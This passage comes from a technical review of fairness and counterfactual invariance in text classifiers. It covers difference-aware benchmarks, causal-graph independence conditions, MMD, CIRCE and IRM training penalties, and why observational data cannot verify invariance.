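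- Common debiasing instructions make this worse.

The correct answers to some factual questions clearly depend on the group. The US compulsory draft has applied only to men. US law requires a shop that bans headwear to reasonably accommodate an applicant's religious practice, so the shop has more freedom to refuse a baseball cap than a hijab. Readers can check these answers against the law, which the benchmark records as of 31 December 2024.

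The claim is weaker for questions of value. One set of questions is based on the view that a false assumption is more harmful when it matches a stereotype, and another on the view that under-represented groups should get extra help in entering an occupation. Someone can accept the hijab example and reject both views. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against averaging scores across their eight sets of questions. A low score on the value questions may therefore reflect disagreement with the benchmark's values rather than an inability to tell groups apart.

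The claim about benchmarks is based on a review of 37 benchmarks, 32 of which favoured models that ignore group differences. The review left out hate speech detection, so it does not cover the classifiers that Garg and colleagues studied.

"Fairness through Difference Awareness" tests models on sets of 2,000 questions. In each set, one group is the right answer to 1,000 questions, and both groups should be treated alike in the other 1,000. DiffAware is the share of the first 1,000 that a model gets right. CtxtAware is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model wrongly favours a group in the other 1,000. A model that picks the right group 600 times and wrongly favours a group 200 times scores 600/1,000 = 0.6 on DiffAware and 600/800 = 0.75 on CtxtAware. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks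 but rarely above 0.75 on these measures. Across ten models, the more capable ones had better CtxtAware scores but no better DiffAware scores.

It is less clear whether the models lacked the ability. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, first decide whether the situation called for different treatment and then answer. This gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

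The improvement does not show that the models classified each case well. Half of the questions in each set called for different treatment, but Llama 3 8B classified at least 98.9% of every set that way. Kimi K2.6 did so for 98.9% of one set and 0.05% of another. On two of the four sets, giving models the correct decision or its opposite made little difference to their final answers. A model can also score well on DiffAware alone by always favouring the right group when it should, even if it favours some group when it shouldn't.

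The evidence that debiasing instructions can do harm is stronger. Wang and colleagues tried four debiasing prompts on three larger models, and DiffAware fell in nearly every case. Models also reversed correct factual answers, for example by denying that women were over-represented in an occupation after saying that they were. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware. The prompts seem to have changed how often models treated groups differently without improving their judgement of when to do so.

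This does not mean unequal treatment should be the default. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models on 421 sentence templates whose correct label is the same whichever of seven groups they name. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. Their stated reasons often described hatred of women as personal dislike. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

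The test suite they used has another 132 templates that do not apply to all seven groups, and 81 of those concern reclaimed slurs. Most of its templates therefore work with any of the groups, but ordinary comments may differ from these hand-picked examples. Whether a change of group should affect the output also depends on the kind of output. Two statements can both be hateful while one does more harm, so changing the group might rightly leave a yes-or-no label the same but change a severity score.

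Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. Following a policy written with domain experts, they labelled each pair by whether the difference affects what a correct response requires, then trained for invariance only on the pairs where the difference is irrelevant. If the policy wrongly classifies a difference as irrelevant, training pushes the model to ignore something that matters, and if it wrongly classifies one as relevant, training does not correct any bias on that pair.

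## Independence conditions that follow from assumed causal graphs

Analysts can't directly check whether most models are invariant to an attribute that should not matter, because they don't have the counterfactual texts. Veitch and colleagues instead look for a consequence of invariance that they can check in observed texts, labels and attributes. The consequence depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text, so the analyst first has to assume a causal graph.

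### The two graphs

Veitch and colleagues split the text X into three parts, according to how each part relates to the attribute Z and the label Y:

- The unaffected part, X_Z^⊥, is the part that Z does not influence. In a shoe review, this might include the facts about the shoes.
- The shared part, X_{Y∧Z}, has a causal connection to both Z and Y. An example is the extra detail in enthusiastic customers' reviews.
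- The label-free part, X_Y^⊥, may depend on Z but has no causal connection to Y. An example is a cheerful tone that readers disregard when they vote.

The analyst does not have to say which words belong to which part, since the argument uses only the causal relationships.

In the causal graph, arrows run from Z to the shared part and the label-free part, and from the shared part and the unaffected part to Y. In the anti-causal graph, the arrows from Z are the same, but the other two run from Y to the shared part and the unaffected part. In both graphs, a dashed line between Y and Z represents an association due to a common cause or selection. Because of this association, a model trained in the usual way tends to use the label-free part, which carries information about Z and so helps predict Y.

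The right graph depends on both the task and how the labels were produced. If the label of a film review is the reviewer's own star rating, the opinion came before the text and the graph is anti-causal. If hired annotators read the review and guess the rating, the text causes the label and the graph is causal. Toxicity labels that annotators assign after reading a comment would also fit the causal graph.

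### Deriving the conditions

Two variables in a causal graph can be associated if an open path connects them. Holding a variable on the path fixed blocks the path, unless that variable is a collider, meaning the path's arrows point into it from both sides. A collider blocks the path unless it, or something it affects, is held fixed.

An invariant predictor can use only the part of the text that Z does not affect. If that part is independent of Z, so is the prediction f(X). The derivation therefore consists of finding which variables, if any, must be held fixed to block every path between that part and Z.

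In the anti-causal graph, every such path starts with the arrow from Y to the unaffected part. That arrow points away from Y, so Y can't be a collider on the path, and holding Y fixed blocks it whether the dashed line stands for confounding or selection. An invariant predictor must therefore satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z given Y, where ⊥ means "is independent of". Among reviews with the same rating, its predictions have the same distribution for every genre.

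Suppose 80% of romance reviews and 40% of horror reviews are positive, and an invariant classifier predicts "positive" for 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones in both genres. It predicts "positive" for 74% of romance reviews and 42% of horror reviews. This gap is compatible with invariance because the true ratings differ between the genres.

In the causal graph, the unaffected part has an arrow into Y. If the dashed line stands only for confounding, every path from the unaffected part to Z passes through Y, and the next arrow on the path, from either the shared part or the common cause, also points into Y. Y is therefore a collider, which blocks these paths unless Y is conditioned on, so an invariant predictor must satisfy the marginal independence f(X) ⊥ Z.

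Conditioning on the label here would be a mistake. Imagine a site where, in relaxed weeks, customers write positive reviews and readers mark only detailed reviews as helpful. In busy weeks, customers write negative reviews and readers mark only brief ones as helpful. Half of the reviews are detailed in both kinds of week, because sentiment does not affect how much detail customers give. A classifier that predicts "helpful" for detailed reviews is invariant to sentiment, and it predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. But among the reviews that readers marked as helpful, it predicts "helpful" for all the positive ones and none of the negative ones.

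Selection in the causal graph is harder to handle. The records include only texts that passed a filter based on both Y and Z, which opens a path from the unaffected part through Y and the filter to Z. Holding Y fixed closes that path but opens the one through the shared part, where Y is a collider. Veitch and colleagues therefore also assume that the association between Y and Z is purely spurious, meaning Y ⊥ X given X_Z^⊥ and Z. In other words, given the unaffected part and the attribute, the rest of the text provides no further information about the label. The shared part then no longer matters, and f(X) ⊥ Z given Y. The assumption would fail if enthusiasm made reviews longer and therefore more helpful.

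These results are their Theorem 3.2. The table's last column gives the fairness metric that each condition matches when Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex.

| Graph | Source of the association between Y and Z | Condition on an invariant predictor | Fairness metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Confounding, selection or both | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y | Equalized odds |
| Causal | Confounding only | f(X) ⊥ Z | Demographic parity |
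| Causal | Selection only, and purely spurious | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y | Equalized odds |
| Causal | Confounding and selection | None from the theorem | None |

Both classifiers are invariant, but the film classifier satisfies equalized odds and fails demographic parity, while the helpfulness classifier does the reverse. Veitch and colleagues suggest that one could treat counterfactual fairness as the basic requirement and use the causal graph to choose between the two metrics. They leave open whether this would be ethically sound. This approach would also make the choice of fairness metric depend on a causal assumption that people may dispute.

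### When the graph leaves out a connection

The causal graph assumes that nothing influences both Z and the unaffected part. Book and clothing reviews break this assumption, because product type affects both sentiment and what the review is about. A classifier that predicts "helpful" for every book review and no clothing review is invariant to sentiment but fails f(X) ⊥ Z. So a model that fails the condition may still be invariant if the analyst chose the wrong graph. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method is too conservative in such cases and discards useful information.

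A more general result by Fawkes and Evans covers this example. They prove that an invariant predictor satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z given S for any valid adjustment set S. This is a set of variables that would be enough to estimate the effect of Z on the prediction, in the sense that

P(f(X(z))) = ∫ P(f(X) | s, z) P(s) ds.

In the book and clothing example, S is the product type. Among book reviews, the classifier makes the same prediction whatever the sentiment, so it satisfies the condition. S is the label in the anti-causal graph and the empty set in the causal graph with only confounding, which gives the same conditions as before. The result also covers continuous attributes, but the analyst needs a record of every variable in S.

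These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for invariance under the assumed graph. For example, the exclusive-or classifier satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z even though changing the sentiment reverses all its predictions.

### Turning the conditions into penalties

To train a model to meet one of these conditions, developers need a measure of how much two distributions of predictions differ. Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It is the largest gap between the averages of any function g under the two distributions:

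MMD(P, Q) = sup_g |E_P[g] − E_Q[g]|.

Here g ranges over a set of smooth functions of limited size. A kernel k, which is a function that scores how similar two predictions are, determines that set. The square of the MMD then has a simple form:

MMD² = E[k(a, a')] + E[k(b, b')] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where a and a' are independent draws from P, and b and b' are independent draws from Q. The MMD is large when predictions resemble others from their own group more than those from the other group. With a Gaussian kernel, k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)²/2σ²), it is zero only if the distributions are identical.

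For example, suppose a model scores every positive review 0.5, half of the negative reviews 0.1 and the other half 0.9. Both groups have a mean of 0.5. With σ = 0.4, the average similarity is 1 among positive reviews, about 0.57 among negative reviews and about 0.61 between the groups. This gives MMD² ≈ 1 + 0.57 − 1.21 ≈ 0.35, so MMD detects a difference that comparing means would miss.

For a binary attribute and label, Veitch and colleagues define two penalties:

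- Marginal penalty: the MMD between the predictions for texts with Z = 0 and those for texts with Z = 1.
- Conditional penalty: the same MMD computed among texts with Y = 0, plus the same MMD computed among texts with Y = 1.

Training then minimizes cross-entropy (the usual classification loss) plus the penalty times a weight λ. Developers estimate the penalty separately on each training batch. The marginal penalty is the right one for the causal graph with confounding, and the conditional penalty is right for the other cases the theorem covers. In the film example, a strong marginal penalty would push a classifier to predict "positive" equally often for romance and horror, although 80% of the romance reviews and only 40% of the horror reviews are positive.

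### Experiments with BERT

In 2021, Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018. Their results are evidence that the choice of penalty can matter, but a poor guide to the size of the effect in current language models.

One experiment used Amazon clothing reviews in which a coin flip determined the suffix on common words such as "the" and "a". The researchers then selected reviews so that the suffix matched the binary review score only 30% of the time. A classifier could label 70% of the training reviews correctly by predicting the opposite of the suffix. Because the customer's opinion came before the text, the theory recommends the conditional penalty. With that penalty, swapping the suffix changed the predicted label for 1.4% of reviews, compared with 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties could also make predicted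 probabilities insensitive to the suffix, but only with very low accuracy. Even with the conditional penalty, the model was not fully invariant, although the researchers had built the data to fit the assumed graph.

Another experiment used the star rating as a stand-in for sentiment in two prediction tasks. Predicting whether readers found a review helpful is causal, while predicting whether the product had a "Clothing" tag is anti-causal because the type of product affects what customers write. To test sensitivity, the researchers replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and the reverse. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the graph made the predicted probabilities less sensitive to the swaps. In the "Clothing" task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive.

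The helpfulness task is weaker evidence that the theory applies to real votes, because the researchers created the association between sentiment and helpfulness by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful. The experiment tests whether the penalty works on an association like the one in the assumed graph, but not whether readers' votes follow that graph.

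The third dataset was MNLI, a set of natural language inference examples in which hypotheses with words such as "not" are much more likely to be labeled "contradiction". The task is anti-causal because annotators wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label. Z indicated whether the text contained a negation word, as a proxy for the annotator's intention to use negation. Veitch and colleagues measured accuracy for each combination of label and Z and reported the lowest, called worst-group accuracy. The conditional penalty improved it considerably and lowered overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty did not improve it over ordinary training. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave every input the same label and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

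The MNLI gain suggests less reliance on a shortcut, but full invariance to negation would be a bad goal for this task. As Joshi and colleagues' distinction implies, a model has to use "not" to interpret many hypotheses correctly. A moderate penalty may help because it does not remove all the model's dependence on the word.

### When the deployment data differ

Invariance to an attribute can also make a model's accuracy more stable when the association between the attribute and the label changes. Veitch and colleagues call two populations causally compatible if they have the same causal graph and the same proportions of each label, and differ only in the distribution of the common cause or the rule for selecting cases. For example, a website might sell few books when the training data are collected and many when the model is deployed, or a classifier trained only on films with at least 100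 reviews might be used on all films.

Their Theorem 4.2 concerns the invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss in the training population, where the loss is squared error or cross-entropy. They prove that the same predictor also has the lowest expected loss among invariant predictors in any causally compatible population, if one of these conditions holds:

- The graph is anti-causal.
- The graph is causal, the association is purely spurious, and it comes from selection alone.
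- The graph is causal, the association is purely spurious, it comes from confounding alone, and the effects of the unaffected part and the confounder on the label add up, so that Y = g(X_Z^⊥) + h(U) + noise. Here U is the confounder, and the noise has mean zero whatever the unaffected part.

The proof uses the fact that the best invariant predictor outputs the expected label given X_Z^⊥, the unaffected part of the text. In the anti-causal graph, Bayes' rule gives this expected label from P(X_Z^⊥ | Y) and P(Y). P(X_Z^⊥ | Y) is the same in all compatible populations because the label produces the unaffected part in the same way, and P(Y) is the same by definition. The best invariant predictor and its expected loss therefore stay the same.

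The site with relaxed and busy weeks shows why the causal case needs additive effects. Suppose 80% of the training reviews come from relaxed weeks, when readers prefer detailed reviews. Predicting "helpful" for detailed reviews is right 80% of the time. If only 20% of reviews in deployment come from relaxed weeks, the same predictor is right 20% of the time. Half of the reviews in each population are helpful, so the populations are causally compatible. But the effect of detail on helpfulness depends on the kind of week, and no method could learn the new relationship from the training data.

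The assumption that label proportions stay the same is also restrictive. A classifier trained on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews may be used on reviews of a product that almost everyone dislikes. The theorem does not cover that change, even if customers write the same way.

To test the theorem, Veitch and colleagues trained BERT on reviews in which the binary sentiment and the label agreed 30% of the time, then varied this share in the test data. Models without a penalty lost accuracy sharply as the share rose, and in the helpfulness task they did worse than chance when it reached 80%. Models with the matching penalty lost less accuracy as the share rose, but they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set because they no longer used the association.

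### Invariance and worst-case accuracy

Theorem 4.2 compares invariant predictors only with one another. Veitch and colleagues show in Theorem 4.4 that a predictor that uses the attribute may do better in every compatible population. In their counterexample, the text contains one binary signal, which is 1 if and only if Y and Z are both 1. For example, suppose reviewers use the word "hilarious" for every good comedy and in no other review, and the text has no other useful information. The review of a good comedy would have lacked the word if the film had been a thriller, so an invariant predictor must give the same output with and without it.

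If half of the films in each genre are good and half of all films are comedies, ignoring the word gives 50% accuracy, while predicting "good" when the word appears and "bad" otherwise gives 75%. The word is also a sign of a good film in every compatible population, so a developer who cares only about worst-case accuracy should use it.

Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor also has the lowest worst-case loss if two conditions hold in addition to those of Theorem 4.2. The association must be purely spurious, which rules out words like "hilarious". There must also be overlap, meaning that any attribute value that occurs with one label also occurs with a different label. The proof uses overlap to construct a population in which the shortcut increases the loss of any predictor that benefited from it in training.

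A developer who wants invariance for fairness may accept losing a useful signal, but one who wants it only for reliability on new data needs evidence that the association is purely spurious.

### Later penalties

The MMD penalties are simplest when Y and Z take few values. If a batch contains 64 reviews with five possible ratings and ten genres, each combination of rating and genre has just over one review on average, which is too few to compare distributions. Continuous labels or attributes make the problem worse.

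Quinzan and colleagues replace the MMD penalties with a kernel-based measure of conditional dependence called HSCIC, which also handles continuous variables and attributes with many dimensions. They also prove a result in the opposite direction to Theorem 3.2. If the prediction is independent of the attribute and a set of other variables W, given a valid adjustment set S, then it is counterfactually invariant in the distributional sense. For text, this requires two strong assumptions:

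- Nothing confounds the attribute and the label in the graphs of Veitch and colleagues.
- A variable and its direct causes together determine the variable's noise. Two customers who would both write "Great shoes" if pleased, but would complain in different words, violate this assumption.

The required independence is also restrictive. If a predictor takes all its inputs from the attribute and W, its output can be independent of the attribute and W given S only if it depends on S alone. This is consistent with Quinzan and colleagues' warning that reducing the measure to zero usually makes predictions too poor to use.

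Quinzan and colleagues choose the weight of the penalty by deciding how much accuracy to give up. They recommend training a model without a penalty, setting a maximum acceptable loss, such as a 5% drop in accuracy, and then searching for the largest weight that keeps the loss within that limit. Their method performed about as well as the MMD penalties on the two text graphs, even with confounding. Their main experiments used synthetic data, simple images and census records.

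*Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin, Deka and colleagues, 2022) introduces CIRCE, a penalty that reduces the difficulty with small batches. The method first uses held-out data to predict the attribute from the label. It subtracts this prediction from the attribute's actual value and penalizes any association between the model's internal representation and the remainder. For example, if 70% of five-star reviews are of romances, a five-star romance review has a remainder of 0.3 and any other five-star review has a remainder of −0.7. Over these reviews, the product of the model's output and the remainder averages to zero if the average output is the same for both kinds of review, and to a positive number if it is higher for romances.

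CIRCE itself applies this idea to many functions of the label, the attribute and the representation. With sufficiently rich kernels, it is zero if and only if the representation is independent of the attribute given the label. CIRCE needs one regression on the label, done before training, while HSCIC needs three regressions and must repeat two of them for every batch. When Pogodin and colleagues used a 20-dimensional label in a synthetic task, HSCIC failed completely and CIRCE did not. Their experiments used synthetic data and images, so the results do not establish an advantage on text.

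*DISCO* (2025) measures dependence with conditional distance correlation. It proves that, under its assumed graph, predictions that are independent of the other attributes given the label have no indirect or spurious counterfactual effect, as the paper defines these effects. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) removes the influence of a third variable by kernel regression and then measures the dependence between the residuals. These methods are better ways to measure or enforce an independence, but the analyst still needs a causal argument for choosing that independence as a sign of invariance.

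### Using several environments instead of a recorded attribute

The penalties above require a record of the attribute for each training text. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method from 2019, requires training data from several environments, such as different websites, in which the shortcut is more reliable in some than in others. In its practical form, IRM minimizes

Σ_e [R^e(Φ) + λ‖∇_{w|w=1} R^e(w·Φ)‖²],

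where R^e is the average loss in environment e and Φ gives the model's scores. The penalty measures how much the loss in each environment would change if someone multiplied all the scores by a number w slightly different from 1. If a shortcut agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, the appropriate weight on it differs between them. A model that relies on the shortcut alone will be overconfident in one environment or underconfident in the other, so the penalty can't be zero in both.

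Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* whether the origin of a shortcut affects how well IRM removes it. They created shortcuts by inserting a word that depended on the label, by introducing a hidden common cause, and by selecting examples. They applied each type to two tasks they considered causal (predicting the helpfulness of book reviews and the topics of news articles) and one they considered anti-causal (predicting whether a plot description belonged to a thriller or a romance). In the test data, the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer.

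IRM was more accurate than ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. For the helpfulness of book reviews with inserted words, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 67.2%. On data that resembled the training data, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate. Grunenwald and colleagues conclude that the origin of the shortcut matters less than whether its instability is visible across the environments.

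This is consistent with the finding that the MMD penalty must match the graph, because IRM relies on different information. If the shortcut were equally reliable in every environment, IRM would have no variation to use and would reduce to ordinary training. The success on the anti-causal task also depended on equal label proportions in all environments, a condition similar to the assumption in Theorem 4.2.

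Results were more mixed for less artificial shortcuts. In a set of online biographies, the researchers selected training examples so that gender strongly predicted profession, then reversed the association in the test data. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. But for attorneys and paralegals, it raised accuracy from 8.4% to only 47.1%, which is worse than guessing.

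In another test, Morgan Freeman's name was added mostly to positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly to negative ones. After ordinary training, accuracy was 87.0% when the name in a test review appeared with its usual sentiment and 57.4% when it did not. With a strong IRM penalty, the two figures were 72.6% and 67.1%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. A weaker penalty slightly improved average accuracy but left most of the sensitivity to names.

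Grunenwald and colleagues did not compare IRM with the MMD penalties. They also trained only a single linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and kept DistilBERT's own parameters fixed. This makes it easier to compare training objectives, but developers usually adjust many more parameters, and a more flexible model may satisfy the penalty without becoming more reliable on new data.

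## Why observational data cannot verify counterfactual invariance

The penalties described above push a model towards an independence that every invariant predictor satisfies under the assumed graph. However, satisfying this independence does not show that a model is even probably invariant. The exclusive-or classifier satisfies it, yet every one of its predictions changes when the irrelevant context changes. This case is extreme, but a model that satisfies the independence can have almost any flip rate, and collecting more reviews does not narrow that range.

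### What the records leave out

Suppose every customer of a shop buys shoes and a hat and reviews one of the two. The shop's records contain "Great shoes", "Great hat", "Bad shoes" and "Bad hat" in equal numbers. A classifier predicts "helpful" for both shoe reviews and "not helpful" for both hat reviews. An analyst can run the classifier on all four reviews, so its behavior is fully known.

The customers may have behaved in either of two ways. In the first case, each customer reviews one particular item whether pleased or not. In the second, half of them review the shoes when pleased and the hat when displeased, and the other half do the reverse. If pleased and displeased customers are equally common, both cases produce the same four reviews in the same numbers. The classifier is invariant to sentiment in the first case, but in the second, changing a customer's sentiment always changes the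 prediction.

Checking counterfactual invariance requires comparing a model's predictions on a text and on the version that would have been written if the irrelevant context had been different. Observational data contain only the first. In a set of product reviews, for example, each customer writes one review, and the other version is never written. This is why Veitch and colleagues describe checking counterfactual invariance as impossible.

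The problem also applies beyond text. A theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues (2022), summarized in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), shows that for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not settle the effects of interventions or the answers to counterfactual questions. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) adds that, outside exceptional models, even complete knowledge of the effects of interventions does not settle counterfactual questions. Even if the shop could assign sentiment at random, it would see the same four reviews in both stories.

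### Adjustment sets

Inference from counterfactual invariance to conditional independence is sound. An invariant predictor satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z given any valid adjustment set S (Fawkes and Evans, Corollary 4.3). *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (Cotta and Maddison, 2024) defines a valid adjustment set as one that satisfies ignorability (S accounts for all the confounding) and positivity (every value of Z can occur at every value of S).

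Suppose S is product type and we look only at book reviews. For displeased customers, f(X(negative)) is the prediction their actual review received. If f is invariant, the same is true for pleased customers. By ignorability, f(X(negative)) has the same distribution in both groups, so the predictions for positive and negative book reviews must have the same distribution.

On a causal graph, S has to block every path between Z and the prediction except those that follow the arrows from Z to the prediction. It also can't include any variable on the way from Z to the prediction, or anything such a variable affects. For example, S can't include review length if enthusiasm makes reviews longer and the classifier responds to length.

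Choosing the wrong set can hide a large effect. Take again 1,000 book reviews, 800 of them positive, and 1,000 clothing reviews, 200 of them positive, and suppose a classifier predicts "helpful" at these rates:

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 50% | 20% |
| Clothing | 100% | 70% |
| Both together | 60% | 60% |

Positive sentiment raises the rate by 30 percentage points for both kinds of product. An analyst who left product type out of the graph would test whether f(X) ⊥ Z and find that it holds exactly. Veitch and colleagues mention omitted common causes like this as one way independence can coexist with an effect. Another is a value of Z that never occurs in the data. For example, if the data include only romance and horror, equal predictions for those two genres don't show whether predictions for documentaries would also be equal.

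### Four response functions and one free parameter

Even with the right adjustment set, independence does not imply invariance. Fawkes and Evans show this with a model of only two binary variables, Z and Y. Z affects Y and nothing affects both, so the empty set is a valid adjustment set. Let Z be 1 for a positive review, and let Y be a classifier's prediction, with 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful".

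Once the noise for a particular review is fixed, the prediction is a function of Z alone. Z and the prediction each take two values, so there are only four such functions, and every review follows one of them. Let p₀ = P(Y = 0 | Z = 0) and p₁ = P(Y = 0 | Z = 1).

| Response function | Prediction if negative | Prediction if positive | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not helpful" | 0 | 0 | λ |
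| Always "helpful" | 1 | 1 | 1 − p₀ − p₁ + λ |
| Follows sentiment | 0 | 1 | p₀ − λ |
| Opposes sentiment | 1 | 0 | p₁ − λ |

The four shares must add up to 1 and reproduce the two rates in the data. That makes three constraints on four unknowns, and λ is what remains free. No share can be negative, so λ lies between max{0, p₀ + p₁ − 1} and min{p₀, p₁}. The first two functions leave the prediction unchanged when sentiment changes, so

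P(Y(0) = Y(1)) = 1 − p₀ − p₁ + 2λ.

This can equal 1 only if p₀ = p₁, which is the independence condition. If the rates were 0.3 and 0.5, λ could be at most 0.3, so at most 80% of predictions could be unchanged. Observational data can therefore refute invariance.

Now let both rates be 0.3, so that the classifier passes the test exactly. Here are three of the possible models:

| λ | Always "not helpful" | Always "helpful" | Follows sentiment | Opposes sentiment | Unchanged |
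|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 15% | 55% | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| 0 | 0% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40% |

In every row, the classifier labels 30% of negative reviews and 30% of positive reviews "not helpful", so no number of reviews can show which row is correct. The share of reviews whose label would stay the same if their sentiment were flipped could be anything from 40% to 100%. If both rates are 50%, the range is 0% to 100%, and the exclusive-or classifier is at 0%.

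Rates close to 0 or 1 narrow the range, because the share of predictions that change can't exceed twice the rarer prediction's rate. If a classifier flags 1% of comments about each of two religions, swapping the religion changes its prediction for at most 2% of comments. But every flagged comment might still have gone unflagged if it had mentioned the other religion.

### How far the problem extends

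Fawkes and Evans generalize the example in three propositions. In the first part of Proposition 4.4, they show that, for any variable Y, no set of independences implies any bound on P(Y(z) = Y(z')). To prove it, they set both rates in the example to 0.5 and add any number of other variables, each independent of everything else. Every possible independence among the variables then holds, but the share of unchanged outcomes can still be anything from 0% to 100%.

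Second, among discrete models that satisfy the independences implied by invariance, the invariant ones have measure zero. In the example with rates of 0.3, λ can take any value in an interval, but only λ = 0.3 gives invariance. In the general proof, a causal model is a list of probabilities for the noise values. Invariance is then a polynomial equation in those probabilities, and a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero.

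The first part matters more in practice. Few developers need exact invariance, and λ = 0.299 would leave 99.8% of predictions unchanged. But they cannot tell from the data whether λ is 0.299 or 0.

Proposition 4.5 covers predictors of the form f(X). No set of independence conditions implies that a non-constant f is invariant, and if f is binary, no such set implies a bound on how often f(X(z)) and f(X(z')) agree. Knowing f completely does not change this, as the shop example shows.

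If the prediction is independent of Z, we can conclude that Z does not affect it only by assuming something like faithfulness, meaning that independences in the data come from missing arrows in the causal graph and not from effects that cancel. Researchers who infer causal graphs from data often make this assumption, and they usually defend it by arguing that exact cancellations have measure zero. Fawkes and Evans consider only models in which the independence already holds, and there the same kind of argument leads them to advise against the inference. Faithfulness is also hard to defend for a model trained with a penalty, because the penalty rewards independence however the model achieves it, including by cancellation.

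Given a valid adjustment set S, the data can verify a weaker property, distributional invariance given S, which still allows individual predictions to change. Fawkes and Evans prove that this property is then equivalent to independence given S, as do Cotta and Maddison, who call it stratified invariance.

A more detailed S makes this property stricter, but adding the text to S does not give counterfactual invariance, because Z affects the text. Fawkes and Evans prove that independences again imply no bound if the conditioning set contains a variable that Z affects and that directly affects the prediction.

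### A known edit rule

Proposition 4.6 is the earlier result that, in almost all discrete causal models, only functions of variables that Z does not affect are invariant. This is because a causal model drawn at random gives every response function positive probability, so for any two texts there is some writer who would produce one under z and the other under z'. An invariant predictor would therefore have to make the same prediction for every text.

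This seems to conflict with an obvious way to build an invariant predictor. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues attached a meaningless suffix to "the" and "a" in reviews. A classifier could delete the suffix from a review before classifying it. It would then return the same value for both versions of every review and could still distinguish good reviews from bad ones. This classifier would be invariant without being constant, even though Z affects its input text.

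The two are compatible because the suffix rule is one of the exceptions that "almost all" allows. Suppose there are 1,000 reviews, each with two versions. That makes 2,000 strings and 2,000² = 4 million functions from the two values of Z to strings. The rule uses only 1,000 of these functions and gives the rest a probability of exactly zero, which a randomly drawn distribution over the functions would almost never do. Alternatively, the analyst can record the review without its suffix as a separate variable. Z doesn't affect that variable, so Proposition 4.6 permits the classifier.

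Observational data can't guarantee counterfactual invariance, so the guarantee has to come from knowledge of how Z changes the text. The guarantee can still hold approximately if that knowledge is slightly wrong. For example, if a software fault altered another word in 1% of reviews, the classifier might no longer be exactly invariant, but at most 1% of its predictions would change.

Masking a list of identity terms works the same way, and an evaluator can enumerate the swaps, but nobody has a comparable rule for sentiment.

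### Do the penalties work anyway?

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is a fundamental limit of observational data, but reply that enforcing the independence works well in practice. With the matching penalty, swapping the suffix changed only 1.4% of predicted labels. This is good evidence about that experiment, but the researchers could count the changed labels only because the edit rule gave them both versions of every review.

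There is reason to expect success there because the rest of a review carries the same information about its rating whichever suffix it has. A classifier with equal error rates for both suffixes therefore gains no accuracy by using the suffix, and the simplest rule to learn is to ignore it.

That reasoning fails when the relation between the rest of the text and the label depends on the attribute. On the site described earlier, customers are positive and readers prefer detailed reviews in relaxed weeks, while customers are negative and readers prefer brief reviews in busy weeks. A classifier could predict "helpful" for positive detailed reviews and negative brief ones. It would be right every time and would label half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones helpful, so the marginal penalty, which is the correct one for this graph, would be zero. But changing a review's sentiment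 while keeping its length would always change the prediction, so training with the penalty would favour the least invariant classifier available.

Tests on real reviews are less conclusive than the suffix experiment, because swapping adjectives from a list only approximates a change of sentiment. Quinzan and colleagues also call invariance "generally untestable in practice from observational data", and they measured it where they could simulate the counterfactuals. For each case, they set the attribute to several values and computed the variance of the predictions, then averaged this variance over all cases. In their synthetic data, the average fell along with the dependence measure they penalized. This supports using such penalties in training, at least for causal models like those they simulated.

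Auditing a finished model is harder. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,000 classifiers on synthetic data with known counterfactuals. A test built on generated counterfactuals rejected nearly all the clearly biased classifiers in almost every task. Tests of demographic parity and equalized odds, the fairness versions of the independence conditions, did much worse, and their rejection rates often did not rise steadily with bias.

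### What would close the gap

Every way of closing the gap adds information that ordinary records lack. According to *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025), researchers mainly infer an individual's counterfactual outcome by restricting the form of the causal equations, for example by assuming monotonicity. In the example with four response functions, monotonicity could mean that positive sentiment never turns a "helpful" prediction into "not helpful". The share of reviews that oppose sentiment, p₁ − λ, is then zero. If the two rates are also equal, λ equals both of them and every prediction is unchanged, so independence and monotonicity together prove invariance. This assumption rules out the classifier for relaxed and busy weeks, because positive sentiment helps its detailed reviews and harms its brief ones.

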